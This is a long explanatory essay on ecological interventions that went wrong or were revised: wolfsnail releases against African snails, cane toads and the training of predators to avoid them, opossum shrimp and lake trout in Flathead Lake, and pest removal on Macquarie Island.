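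The evidence from Hawaii is less clear. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* attributes the extinction of some native snails there to the wolfsnail, but people had also collected Hawaiian tree snails heavily, which may already have reduced their numbers.

Later reviews call the programme a failure against the African snail too. Without monitoring, the size of any effect is hard to judge, and the agencies had no measurements to support sending wolfsnails anywhere else. The releases continued anyway, and *Moorean tree snail survival revisited* dates those on other Society Islands to the 1980s and 1990s. On Huahine, *Partula* were still abundant in 1991, seven years after Clarke and colleagues published their warning. By 1994 wolfsnails had arrived and almost all the *Partula* were dead.

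The releases most likely continued because saving tree snails was not part of the job. Each new island had African snails eating its crops, and a free predator was available. This is an inference from the order of events, and no document establishes the motive. If it is right, the first releases followed mainly from a wrong model and the later ones from a wrong goal, because by then the likely result was easy to look up.

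### Instruments that breed, spread and evolve

China's leaders stopped the killing of sparrows with an order, but Australia's government could not have stopped the toads from breeding by reversing its decision. A female can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time, and the descendants of those 101 toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres.

A farmer can stop spraying a pesticide that doesn't work, but a manager can't easily recall a predator that is breeding in the wild, so most of the damage can come after the failure is discovered. Field trials make sense when the manager can end them, but releasing a breeding population commits the manager before the result is known. Laboratory trials avoid this problem. In 2026, *Two Pellioditis biocontrol nematode species infect Ariolimax columbianus, the Pacific banana slug* reported that two worms intended for biological control also infect a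 native slug and raise its death rate. Regulators can still use that finding to decide where to allow the worms.

The toads have also changed. In Hawaii they don't move around much, but in Australia they have spread by up to 55 kilometres a year. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that toads at the western front disperse far faster than those behind it. Downie cites research by Ben Phillips and colleagues that found this speed evolved as the toads advanced.

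The process needs no advantage to being fast beyond arriving early. The toads at the front are the ones that travelled furthest, and they breed with each other because the slow ones are many kilometres behind. If speed is partly inherited, their young will be faster than average. The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, gives the size of the change:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

Here *S* is how far the parents exceed the average of their generation, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is the gain in the next generation. Suppose that toads move 10 kilometres a year on average, that those reaching the front move 14, and that *h*² is 0.25. Then *S* is 4 and *R* is 1, so the next generation at the front averages 11 kilometres a year. If every generation gains another 1 kilometre a year, the speed doubles after ten generations. These numbers are invented, but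 the example shows why a forecast based on the toads' early progress would have been much too low. In 1947 Queensland officials doubted that toads could have reached Brisbane and thought the south of the state too dry for them to breed much.

### Teaching predators to avoid toads

Since nobody can remove the toads from the tropics, some biologists have tried changing the predators' behaviour. Many animals that fall ill after eating something will refuse it later, a response called conditioned taste aversion. Small toads carry little poison, so a lizard that eats one gets sick but survives. But large adults lead the invasion, so the first toad a lizard eats usually kills it.

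The Conversation's *Yes, you heard right* proposed releasing young toads just ahead of the invasion front, and acknowledged the irony of copying Mungomery. The important difference from the original release is that the toads were about to arrive anyway. The biologists also started with a small trial, using a fishing pole to offer young toads to wild yellow-spotted monitors. Australian Geographic's *Baby cane toads to teach goannas important lesson* reported that untrained lizards survived for at most 183 days after adult toads arrived, while some trained ones lived for up to 500.

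*Teacher toads* (Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues, 2024) reports the full-scale trial. The team chose seven areas in the Kimberley, in Western Australia's far north, that toads would soon reach. Over two wet seasons, it released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads in three of them, and used cameras to count monitor lizards before and after adult toads arrived. Monitor numbers fell by up to 94 percent in the untreated areas, but ended at 35 to 140 percent of their earlier level in the treated ones (Molloy, 2024, *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*).

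That is a big difference, although the treated area that fared worst still lost about two thirds of its lizards. Georgia Ward-Fear, who led the trial, expects the effect to last because breeding toads will supply small ones to teach each new generation of monitors. The survey by Pettit and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because monitors are still rare in most places that toads invaded decades ago, even though young toads have been there just as long. Perhaps too few lizards survived the first wave there to rebuild a population, in which case the training would solve the problem. Longer monitoring in the Kimberley is needed to find out.

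Crocodiles needed a different bait. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) describes baits made by removing the poisonous parts from dead toads and injecting the rest with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The team hung 2,395 of these baits over the water at four Kimberley sites. Over five nights, the share that crocodiles took fell from 92 to 51 percent. To check that the animals weren't just full, the team also hung chicken necks on the first and last nights. At one site on the last night, crocodiles took 76 percent of the chicken and 26 percent of the toad.

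The best data on deaths come from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where toads arrived in 2019 and the team set baits in September and October 2021. The team set no baits at Roundwater, a group of pools 5 kilometres downstream. Percentages are shares of the local population.

| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | – |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
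| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues calculate that baiting cut deaths by 95 percent, but this compares the few weeks after baiting with the whole of 2020. Nine of the crocodiles that died in 2021 died before the trial ended, so deaths may already have been falling, perhaps because the crocodiles most likely to eat toads were dead. Roundwater had only about 20 crocodiles, and it was the only comparison site because the team thought it wrong to leave more animals unprotected. Still, crocodiles kept dying at Roundwater while deaths mostly stopped at Danggu. The team baited another gorge in the first dry season after toads arrived, and nobody found a dead crocodile there after the baiting that year or the next. The rise in deaths at Danggu in 2022 suggests that managers will need to repeat the baiting.

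### Keeping toads away from water

Cane toads can be stopped in dry country because they need regular access to water to survive the months without rain. Cattle stations unintentionally supply it by pumping groundwater into open earth dams, which lets toads live in places that would otherwise be too dry. Landholders can get rid of the toads by replacing the dams with closed tanks that feed raised troughs, where cattle can drink but toads cannot. Unlike poison or trapping, this works on every toad in the area at once, and it doesn't need repeating as long as the plumbing doesn't leak.

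The next test, a plan to halt the toads with modified troughs, will be much larger. In November 2026, 6PR reported that the plan had received its final funding and approval (*Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion*, 2026). Toads have crossed most of the Kimberley, and Ward-Fear and Shine expected them to reach the west coast at Broome within a few years (*We can't eradicate deadly cane toads*, 2024).

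Elsewhere, the task is to catch stowaway toads before they breed. People caught single toads in South Australia (The Queenslander, *Cane toad’s removal a ‘huge relief’ for southern state*, 2026) and New Zealand in the same month. *Cane toad capture hailed biosecurity win* (SunLive, 2026) credits a local tip-off for the New Zealand capture. Removing a single toad is easy, but complete removal probably stops being easy once toads breed.

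### Returning *Partula* to the islands

Because Clarke and Murray noticed the collapse early, biologists collected some *Partula* for captive breeding before the last wild ones died. In 1991 they took 246 snails from two sites on Huahine. Some species nearly died out even in captivity. *Partula tohiveana* fell to four individuals but recovered, and after decades of breeding it now lives in the wild again.

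The wolfsnails are still on the islands, though in far smaller numbers since they ate most of their prey. Another introduced predator, the New Guinea flatworm, now lives there too, but since 2004 surveyors have found surviving tree snails in dozens of valleys on Tahiti and Moorea. One population on Moorea had returned to its old density by 2012. In one valley on Tahiti, the remaining *Partula* tree snails disappeared after wolfsnail numbers rebounded in 2008, but several groups of *Partula* later turned up elsewhere in the valley.

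Gerlach infers that the snails survive as scattered groups that die out in one place and start again in another. A statistical analysis of the monitoring plots found no clear link between the number of predators and the number of *Partula*, but so many searches found no snails that the analysis could easily have missed a link. If Gerlach is right, biologists returning captive snails should spread them over several connected patches of forest, so that a surge of wolfsnails in one patch doesn't kill them all.

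## Opossum shrimp in Flathead Lake

Governments released the cane toad and the rosy wolfsnail to eat pests, but fisheries managers in Montana released the opossum shrimp, *Mysis*, as food for kokanee, a kind of sockeye salmon that never goes to sea. The shrimp is one to two centimetres long and carries its young in a pouch. Six years after biologists first found the shrimp in Flathead Lake, the kokanee had almost disappeared, and the losses spread to bald eagles and a native trout.

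### Stocking the lakes upstream

Flathead Lake covers 482 square kilometres in northwest Montana. Ten fish species are native to the lake and its rivers, including bull trout and westslope cutthroat trout. Managers began adding other species around 1890, and *Long-Term Effects of Nonnative Species Introductions to Flathead Lake, Montana* (Ellis, 2012) reports more than 19 of them. Lake trout arrived in 1905 and kokanee in 1916. Kokanee then replaced the native cutthroat as the main sport fish.

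Whitefish Pilot's *Species introductions to lake could be disaster* recounts that managers stocked opossum shrimp in 12 lakes, not including Flathead Lake, in 1968, 1975 and 1976, expecting them to feed kokanee and lake trout. The shrimp took hold in about half of those lakes, including Whitefish Lake and Swan Lake, which drain into Flathead Lake. Managers had no means of keeping the shrimp in the stocked lakes, and they drifted downstream. Biologists first collected them in Flathead Lake in 1981.

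### Why kokanee went hungry

Spencer, McClelland and Stanford (1991) explain in *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* that kokanee feed in the top 30 metres of water during the day, especially around dawn and dusk. The shrimp spend the day below that depth, on or near the bottom, and rise at night, when kokanee cannot hunt them well. When the researchers sampled the middle of the lake in August 1988, every shrimp they found at midday was at the bottom.

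At night the shrimp ate cladocerans, tiny crustaceans that swim slowly and are easy to catch, and that both shrimp and kokanee prefer. Cladocerans in Flathead Lake fell from an average of 2.8 per litre in 1972–73 to 0.35 in 1988, and two of the four main species vanished from the samples for a few years. These averages compare only one year before the shrimp arrived with one year after, but cladocerans also declined in other lakes that received shrimp.

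A simple sum suggests that the plan would have struggled even if kokanee could have caught the shrimp. Suppose the shrimp eat a share *s* of the kokanee's plankton and turn a share *e* of what they eat into shrimp flesh, and kokanee then catch a share *c* of that flesh. Compared with a lake without shrimp, the food available to kokanee is

1 − *s* + (*s* × *e* × *c*).

If the shrimp eat half the plankton and turn a fifth of it into flesh, kokanee have 50 percent of their former food when they catch no shrimp and 60 percent when they catch every one. The numbers are invented, but *e* is always below 1 because animals burn much of what they eat. The shrimp can therefore add to the kokanee's food only if they also bring in food from somewhere kokanee don't feed, such as deep water or another part of the lake. (The sum ignores the effort a fish saves by catching one large item instead of many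 small ones.)

### The success in Kootenay Lake

Managers had seen shrimp apparently work in Kootenay Lake, British Columbia, where they were introduced in 1949 and 1950. *Some Impacts of Man on Kootenay Lake and Its Salmonoids* (Northcote, 1973) reports that the shrimp were meant to benefit rainbow trout. The trout changed little, but kokanee in the lake's west arm grew much larger. In the late 1940s, adult kokanee were all under 30 centimetres long. By the later 1960s, fish of more than 45 centimetres and 2 kilograms were not unusual in the west arm, and anglers were catching up to 50,000 kokanee a year from the lake. Managers went on to stock shrimp in more than 100 lakes in the northwestern United States and Canada, mainly to benefit kokanee.

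In Kootenay, unlike in most of those lakes, currents rising from the deep main basin carried shrimp into shallow water, where they had no dark bottom to retreat to by day. Kokanee in the shallows could eat shrimp that had fed on plankton from elsewhere in the lake, the kind of outside supply that the sum above requires.

Evidence from elsewhere in Kootenay Lake suggested that shrimp alone were not enough to make kokanee much bigger. Kokanee in the north and south arms lived with the same shrimp, but in the mid-1960s they still ate a lot of plankton in summer and had grown only slightly bigger. The lake's nutrient supply had also changed. A fertilizer plant on a tributary released phosphate from 1953, and the main river's yearly load of phosphorus rose from an estimated 232 tonnes in 1951 to nearly 1,000 in the 1960s. Northcote thought the extra nutrients might have helped kokanee by increasing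 the plankton, but attributed most of the growth in the west arm to the shrimp.

The managers had learned the rule "add shrimp and kokanee will grow", but the evidence supported it only where currents carry shrimp into shallow water. Kokanee in the west arm would grow bigger whether or not the currents were necessary, so further success there could not have shown whether they were. Managers needed results from a deep lake without those currents. Queensland's entomologists had made a similar mistake when they relied on the toad's record in Puerto Rico, where the beetles returned to the ground every morning.

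In 1968, Montana's managers could reasonably have missed the difference, because Northcote did not publish the explanation about currents until 1972. But they still stocked Swan Lake in 1975 and made further releases in 1976. By then, kokanee had also declined sharply in British Columbia's Okanagan Lake, which had received shrimp in 1966. That decline began in the early 1970s, though the lake was losing nutrients too. If managers had stocked a few deep lakes and waited ten years, they would probably have learned enough to stop. Instead, they stocked many lakes before anyone knew the results of the earlier introductions.

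Even Kootenay's success did not last. Its kokanee declined in the 1970s, after a new dam upstream trapped nutrients and altered the flow of water.

### From plankton to eagles

Most of Flathead Lake's kokanee spawned in McDonald Creek, 100 kilometres upstream in Glacier National Park. State biologists counted the fish there every two weeks in autumn, and other researchers counted bald eagles each week from a canoe. In the lake, the shrimp reached 49 per square metre in 1985, peaked in 1986 and then declined for three years. Spencer and colleagues put the various counts together:

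| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning kokanee, highest count of the year | 26,000 to 118,000 (1979–85) | 330 (1987), 50 (1989) |
| Kokanee caught by anglers each year | Often over 100,000 (to 1985) | Under 6,000 (1987), none reported (1988 and 1989) |
| Bald eagles, highest count of the year | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |
| Visits to the park's eagle-viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | Under 1,000 (1989) |

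The kokanee's sudden collapse after the shrimp multiplied is strong evidence that the shrimp caused it, although dams and fishing also put pressure on the population. Hydroelectric dams changed the water level and left eggs to dry out along the lakeshore and in the river. But the dams had been there for more than 30 years, and the lake still held several hundred thousand adult kokanee until the mid-1980s. Most of their young came from McDonald Creek, which the dams did not disturb. Anglers often took at least half of the adult fish in a year, and a less heavily fished population might have lasted longer.

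It is less clear how much of the collapse was due to hunger. Kokanee live three or four years before they spawn, so if only the youngest had starved, the spawning run should have taken longer to fail. The researchers pointed out that adults depend on cladocerans too. They also suspected that lake trout contributed to the collapse. Lake trout can feed near the bottom, where they can reach the shrimp by day. More young lake trout probably survived on this new food, and lake trout eat a lot of kokanee, though nobody had measured how many.

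The eagles at the end of this chain lived a long way from the shrimp and ate neither shrimp nor plankton. Harm over so many steps seems to be rare among recorded cases. Researchers had put wing markers on 121 eagles and radio transmitters on 66. Tracking suggested that at least several hundred eagles still passed the creek each autumn but quickly flew on south, so the counts do not show that the eagles died. They probably had not moved to two reservoirs with growing kokanee populations, as local newspapers supposed, because observers saw at most one marked eagle a year at one reservoir and none at the other. Spencer and colleagues worried that more eagles, especially young ones, would die on migration or in winter.

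The eagle gathering was a side effect of the earlier introduction of kokanee. Observers first saw kokanee in the creek in 1935 and first reported a gathering of eagles in 1939. By the 1980s, the eagles could not easily go back to their older foods, because bison and elk carcasses on the plains and salmon in the upper Columbia River had become scarce or disappeared. Removing every introduced species from the lake would not have brought the eagles back to McDonald Creek.

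### Lake trout take over

Bull trout lived alongside introduced lake trout for most of the twentieth century. *Lake trout (Salvelinus namaycush) suppression for bull trout (Salvelinus confluentus) recovery* dates their displacement to the years after 1984, when shrimp became abundant. Managers had correctly forecast that shrimp would feed lake trout, and this extra food did more lasting damage than their mistake about kokanee. In 1991, ten years after the shrimp arrived, Spencer and colleagues still didn't know how the shrimp were affecting bull trout. Bull trout are now federally listed as threatened. Hungry Horse Dam also contributed to their decline by cutting them off from part of the river system.

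Managers would not have released the shrimp if they had foreseen the kokanee collapse, so that part of the failure came from a wrong model of the lake. The decline in bull trout is harder to attribute to a wrong model, because managers had spent decades adding fish for sport and might have accepted fewer bull trout if the kokanee had thrived.

The lake has not returned to its earlier condition. Managers kept reintroducing kokanee into the late 1990s, but the fishery now consists mostly of lake trout. Flathead Lake Biological Station's *2025 State of the Lake* shows shrimp numbers rising and falling in roughly ten-year cycles, with some sign of a slow overall increase. Small copepods and rotifers have replaced large cladocerans as the dominant plankton.

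### Contests, nets and the price of fewer lake trout

Nobody has a way to remove the shrimp, so managers try to reduce the number of lake trout. The state manages the northern half of the lake, and the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes manage the southern half, which lies on their reservation. In 2000 the state and the tribes adopted a joint plan to increase native trout while keeping a viable fishery for anglers. These aims conflict because anglers depend on lake trout. *Efforts to Reduce Lake Trout in Flathead Lake to Benefit Bull Trout*, by the tribal biologist Barry Hansen, reports that lake trout make up more than 80 percent of the fishery in most years.

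The tribes began with Mack Days, fishing contests that have offered prizes for catching lake trout since 2002. In 2009 they concluded that angling was unlikely to be enough. Daily Inter Lake's *Tribes wrapping up spring netting* reported that Hansen doubted the contests could ever grow big enough. The tribes started using gill nets in 2014. Their goal is to cut the number of lake trout aged eight or older by 75 percent. A simulation predicted that this would reduce predation on bull trout by 90 percent.

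The Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes' *Summary of Activities in 2023 of the Lake Trout Suppression Program* (2024) reports that contests and nets had removed nearly 1.1 million lake trout by the end of 2023. Netting removed 36,715 that year, about half of what the tribes had planned, while the contests exceeded their targets. The year's total was 112,514 fish, including an estimated 25,000 from ordinary angling.

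These catches don't clearly show whether the lake trout population is shrinking. Tristan Scott, a journalist at the *Flathead Beacon*, reports that the tribes aim to remove 143,000 fish a year from a population of about 1.5 million to start reducing it. By that standard, the 2023 catch was too small. But Montana Public Radio (2019) reported that catches in the tribes' annual surveys were already trending down, which Hansen attributed to the removals.

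The number of lake trout killed is a proxy, like the number of dead sparrows in China, and a large catch can come from a growing population as easily as from a shrinking one. The tribes therefore also track the native fish and review the evidence before setting each year's target. Under their plan, they can remove lake trout faster if bull trout fall below an agreed level, or more slowly if the nets kill too many native fish.

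Bull trout have not clearly recovered. The best measure, a count of their nests in eight streams, has stayed low and fairly steady, with increases in some northern tributaries. Autumn survey nets show a decline since 2000, but they catch only about one bull trout for every eight nets, so chance has a large effect. Cutthroat trout numbers have been low since 2014. Before the netting began, Native News reported that tribal scientists thought the contests had only kept bull trout from declining further. Preventing further decline may still be the main benefit, but with no similar lake left alone for comparison, the steady nest count could also mean that the removals make little difference.

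The nets also catch bull trout. The tribes avoid netting in shallow water and where rivers enter and leave the lake, but the yearly bycatch has ranged from 8 bull trout in 2014 to 65 in 2020. A small change in method can greatly affect bycatch. In 2020, finer-mesh nets made up about a tenth of those set but caught about half of the bull trout. Bycatch was also a concern in the state's own netting trial on Swan Lake, which removed 21,330 lake trout (Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Montana Releases Report Evaluating Lake Trout Gill-Netting*).

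All this takes money and labour every year. Anderson Broadcasting (2025) reported up to $225,000 in prizes for the autumn 2025 contest. Tribal crews set nets four days a week from March to December, according to the Bonneville Power Administration's *Nonnative Fish Suppression in Flathead Lake* (2026). Bonneville, a federal agency that sells electricity from dams, proposed in July 2026 to keep helping to fund the programme as compensation for the harm that Hungry Horse Dam does to trout. It also decided that the work needed no further environmental review. Scott calls the effort "prohibitively expensive", though the tribes have earned some money by selling the fish since 2017. The tribes intend to hold lake trout at the target level indefinitely, so the expense would continue after they reached it.

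The state and the tribes have disagreed about netting. Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Montana Holds Back Support For Lake Trout Netting On Flathead Lake* reports that Montana's wildlife agency withdrew its support for the tribes' environmental review of the project and asked for more public consultation. Some anglers object to the results. Montana Outdoor's *Flathead Lake's Fishery Is Shifting* (2025) includes an anonymous letter complaining that the big lake trout are gone, that young ones are multiplying because fewer adults eat them, and that fishing guides are losing business.

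The letter is weak evidence, but removing large predators could well have that effect on the young. But netting is probably not the only reason trophy fish are scarce. In 1991, long before the contests began, Spencer and colleagues noted that lake trout of 10 to 20 kilograms seemed less common than when there were kokanee to eat. The letter also warns that smaller prizes will drive anglers away, which would be a serious problem because the contests rely on a few dedicated people. In autumn 2025, 116 anglers turned in all 19,144 fish, about 165 each (Daily Inter Lake's *Kalispell angler Terry Krogstad wins Fall Mack Days* (2025)). However, the catch was slightly higher than the year before, and that contest again offered a fish worth $10,000.

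The state has since moved some way towards the tribes' priorities. *Flathead Fish Shake-Up...Some Stay, Some Go* (Angela Montana, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state proposed fishing rules for 2027 and 2028 that would protect bull trout more and certain introduced fish less. The state is also asking anglers to report and kill any brown trout they catch, to try to keep another introduced predator from becoming established.

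## Removing cats, then rabbits and rodents, from Macquarie Island

Managers removed every introduced mammal that had settled on Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean, whereas nobody has found a way to remove the toads from tropical Australia or the shrimp from Flathead Lake. But the managers removed the cats about ten years before the rabbits, and in between, rabbits badly damaged the island's vegetation. Ecologists disagree about how much of that damage came from removing the cats. The later operation against rabbits, rats and mice killed more than 2,000 native birds. It succeeded on the second attempt, after managers stopped the first and changed the plan.

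### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Macquarie Island belongs to the Australian state of Tasmania and lies about 1,500 kilometres south-east of it. The island is 34 kilometres long and up to 5 kilometres wide. Sealers discovered it in 1810. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that rats and mice came ashore by accident and cats probably on purpose. Sealers later brought rabbits for food. Two land birds that lived nowhere else, a rail and a parakeet, died out.

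In the early 1970s, cats killed an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, mostly petrels and other burrow-nesting birds. *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off* (Bird, Shaw and Fuller, 2024) estimates that cats killed about 11,000 white-headed petrels a year. Only 15 percent of that species' nests produced a chick that survived to fly.

Rabbits were eating the island's plants, and in 1960 two botanists predicted that its grassland was "doomed to destruction". In 1966 managers released myxoma virus, which causes a deadly rabbit disease, but it failed to spread, presumably because no insect on the island carried it from rabbit to rabbit. They brought in rabbit fleas to carry the virus in 1968, spent ten years spreading them, and released the virus again in December 1978.

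This time it worked. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, estimate that the island had about 355,000 rabbits in June 1977 and fewer than 30,000 ten years later. They scaled up monthly binocular counts from fixed two-hectare plots to the whole island, and multiplied them by about 2.3 because a thermal camera had shown that observers with binoculars missed more than half of the rabbits. Earlier estimates, including those in the dispute described below, lack this correction and are therefore much lower.

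With rabbits scarce, the vegetation grew back for about 20 years, but managers worried that hungry cats would wipe out the remaining seabirds. The estimate of 60,000 dates from before the virus, so cats were already killing seabirds when they had plenty of rabbits to eat. Innovations-report's *While the cat's away* describes them as turning to seabirds only after rabbits became scarce. The parks service had trapped and shot cats since 1975. In 1998 it began a federally funded project to remove them all, and it killed the last one in 2000.

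### The damage after 2000

Rabbit numbers rose slowly from the mid to late 1990s and then quickly, to about 221,600 in 2005. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) measured the effect on plants with vegetation plots and satellite images. By 2007 the vegetation had changed across nearly 40 percent of the island, and the change was moderate or severe across almost 20 percent. Rabbits had turned complex plant communities into short lawn or bare ground.

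The harm reached animals with no direct connection to cats. Landslides became more common on slopes without plants to hold the soil, and one killed hundreds of king penguins. Stream samples averaged 11.6 kinds of invertebrate per site in 1992, when rabbits were few, and between 7.4 and 8.4 in 2008 and 2010. Cleeland, Pardo and colleagues (2020), in *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, followed marked albatrosses of three species for 20 years. As rabbits multiplied, the modelled chance that an adult would breed in a given year fell by 26 to 50 percent, depending on the species. In two of the species, the fall came four and a half years after the rabbit peak.

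### Did removing the cats cause it?

Bergstrom and colleagues thought that removing the cats had caused a trophic cascade, in which fewer cats meant more rabbits and fewer plants. Their statistical models related rabbit numbers to the weather and to whether cats and the virus were present. Over the full record from 1974, the virus and rainfall predicted rabbit numbers best. Cats became a significant predictor when the ecologists left out the few years before the virus arrived and treated it as present throughout.

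The virus, however, was running out. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues point out in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the parks service received no new stock between early 1999 and late 2000. The laboratory then made one last batch, which expired in April 2002. Rangers used it on smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. By 2004 many live rabbits also carried antibodies, which meant they had been exposed to the virus and had so far survived. The critics had a stake in the matter, since one of them, Keith Springer, worked for the parks service that had removed the cats. But the dates of the virus supply are easy to check, and the original models did not account for them.

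The two sides also disagreed about whether cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Dowding and colleagues noted that rabbits had established themselves on an island that already had many cats, and that rabbits were abundant in the 1970s, before anyone had reduced cat numbers much. Bergstrom and colleagues answered that cats then had plenty of seabirds to eat, whereas by 1997 rabbits were their only major food.

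Another argument concerned the cats' appetite. From what cats ate, the original paper had calculated that they could consume between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which on the old counts was most or all of them. The critics replied that this ignored births. A breeding female on Macquarie produced an average of 19.3 young in the 1974–75 season, so 2,000 females would produce

2,000 × 19.3 = 38,600

young in a season, far more than the cats could eat. This sum has its own weakness, since many young rabbits die of other causes, and the survivors that cats take may be the ones that would have bred. But if the later and higher estimates of rabbit numbers are right, cats could not have eaten most of the population either.

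### The re-estimate

In their reply, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, replaced "virus present or absent" with the amount of virus released each year. Rangers spread the disease by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it, and the parks service supplied its yearly tally of hits. The new model covered 1991 to 2006 and had the form

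log₁₀ *R* = *a* + 0.165*C* − 0.00034*H*,

where *R* is the number of rabbits, *a* is a constant, *C* is 0 while there were cats and 1 afterwards, and *H* is the number of hits. Because the last batch had expired, the ecologists set *H* to 1 from 2003 onward.

According to this model, removing the cats multiplied rabbit numbers by about 1.5 (10^0.165), adding roughly 20,000 rabbits. A second, higher set of counts gave a multiplier of about 1.8 and an increase of roughly 40,000. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that the cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down and that the change in virus releases had made little difference.

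Their equation does not really support the second conclusion. They call the effect of the virus small, but 0.00034 is the effect of a single hit. In this model, a drop of 485 hits a year (0.165 / 0.00034) would raise rabbit numbers as much as removing every cat. The scale on the reply's chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600, so a drop of 485 is well within the possible range. With the higher counts, the model could not clearly distinguish the effect of the virus from zero, but 16 years is not much data for separating the effects of two changes that happened so close together.

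Statisticians call two causes confounded when they change together in this way. Setting out the periods side by side shows which comparison is missing:

| Period | Cats | Virus | Rabbits (Terauds and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Present | None in effect | Up to about 355,000 |
| Late 1980s to mid-1990s | Present | Regular releases | Under 30,000 |
| 2001–05 | None | Ageing stock on shrinking areas | Rising to about 221,600 |
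| 2007–10 | None | No releases | About 135,700 by 2010 |

The first two rows show that the virus worked and that cats alone had not kept rabbits scarce. Managers never had several years with no cats and a full supply of virus, so they could not learn how much the cats had helped control rabbits. The last row helps little, because by then the rabbits had eaten so much that a lack of food was probably limiting their numbers.

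The timing is weak evidence that removing the cats helped the rabbits increase. Rabbit numbers seem to have started rising around 1996, when intensive cat trapping began, and before the virus supply failed in 1999. But eight count plots are too few to date the rise that precisely, and the rabbits also had 20 years of regrown plants to eat. Cats may also have limited rabbits only while the virus kept rabbits few and weak, because myxoma blinds rabbits and makes them easy to catch. If so, the cats' effect depended on the virus, and no fixed number of rabbits can be attributed to removing the cats. Removing them probably made the surge larger, but by an amount that cannot be estimated from the data.

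### A plan that relied on one laboratory

The parks service's 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase, and it included money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues object that the plan gave this risk one sentence and focused mainly on what cats would do to seabirds if rabbits became scarce. Nobody expected virus production to end. The planners' view of the ecology was reasonable, but they relied on a virus from a single supplier and had no substitute ready.

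By late 2000 the dispute about cats hardly mattered for the next decision, because under both explanations rabbits would increase once the virus ran out, and the last batch had an expiry date. But the governments did not commit full funding to removing the rabbits until June 2007. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that managers who took the cats' role seriously would have looked for other controls, and for money, much sooner. That seems right, though the expiry date alone was reason enough to start looking.

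### The cost of leaving the cats

The parks service had good reason not to wait until it could remove everything at once. When it planned the cat project, nobody had a method for clearing rabbits and rodents from an island of that size, and waiting would have let the cats keep killing birds for another decade. Because so few burrowing seabirds remained by the 1990s, the cats were probably killing well below 60,000 a year, but each death mattered more. Bird and colleagues think that white-headed petrels were close to extinction before the cats were removed. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 for the first time in more than 80 years.

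Vegetation can also regrow, as it did after 1978, but the rail and the parakeet are extinct. Bergstrom and colleagues agreed that removing the cats was much needed, but criticised how little managers had planned for its effects.

They also warned that repairing the damage would cost more than AU$24 million. Dowding and colleagues showed that this was not an extra cost, although many readers took it as the price of the mistake. A 1991 management plan already included removing or controlling the rabbits, rats and mice once a technique was available. Most of the money would go on bait, ships and helicopters, and the total would have been about the same with cats present or with fewer rabbits.

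Given that managers had to work in stages, they were right to remove the cats first. Removing the rabbits first would have been worse, because it would have left the cats with little to eat except birds.

### Stopping the first baiting

In 2001 New Zealand cleared rats from Campbell Island, which had seemed too large and remote for that to work. This success encouraged Tasmania's parks service, which began planning in late 2004 to remove all three of Macquarie's remaining pests together. One poison bait would work on all of them, so a single operation would be cheaper. It would also leave no pest behind to benefit from the loss of the others. Macquarie was about 13 times larger than any island where people had previously tried to remove ship rats.

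Helicopters would drop cereal pellets over the entire island. The pellets contained brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. Hunters with dogs would then search for surviving rabbits for three years, followed by two years of monitoring. The service chose winter for the drop because the pests are hungry then and most of the native wildlife is away at sea. It also spent five years on trials, including tests of which animals ate the bait and how penguins reacted to helicopters.

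In the first attempt, in 2010, the team arrived a month late because the ship was being surveyed, and low cloud and wind then grounded the helicopters for three weeks. Around 20 July, after spreading 8 percent of the bait over about a tenth of the island, the managers stopped because they judged that they probably could not finish before the wildlife returned in spring. After a partial baiting, the surviving pests breed back, but the poison still kills birds, so stopping early avoided many deaths that would have achieved nothing lasting.

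Even this small amount of bait killed many birds. Some ate the pellets, and others scavenged poisoned rabbits. Over the following months, searchers found 960 dead birds, including 323 giant petrels, which Australia lists as threatened. Planners had expected some deaths, but the seabird biologist Rachael Alderman writes in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* that substantially more birds died than many people had anticipated.

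### The review and the second virus

The deaths of hundreds of birds led the Australian and Tasmanian governments to review the project. The review found that abandoning it would do more environmental harm than finishing it, but that the team had to protect birds better. The federal environment department would not issue new permits until it had accepted a plan for doing so. The deaths prompted this revision, whereas adaptive management, a formal method, schedules revisions in advance.

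The most useful change was to release a different virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, before baiting began, so that there would be fewer poisoned rabbit carcasses for birds to eat. The idea came from a group of New Zealand specialists in island eradication. Terauds and colleagues say the review committee recommended it on that group's advice, but Springer, who managed the project, says the advice was separate from the formal review. In *Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*, Springer and Carmichael (2012) complain that the review panel included nobody who had carried out an eradication.

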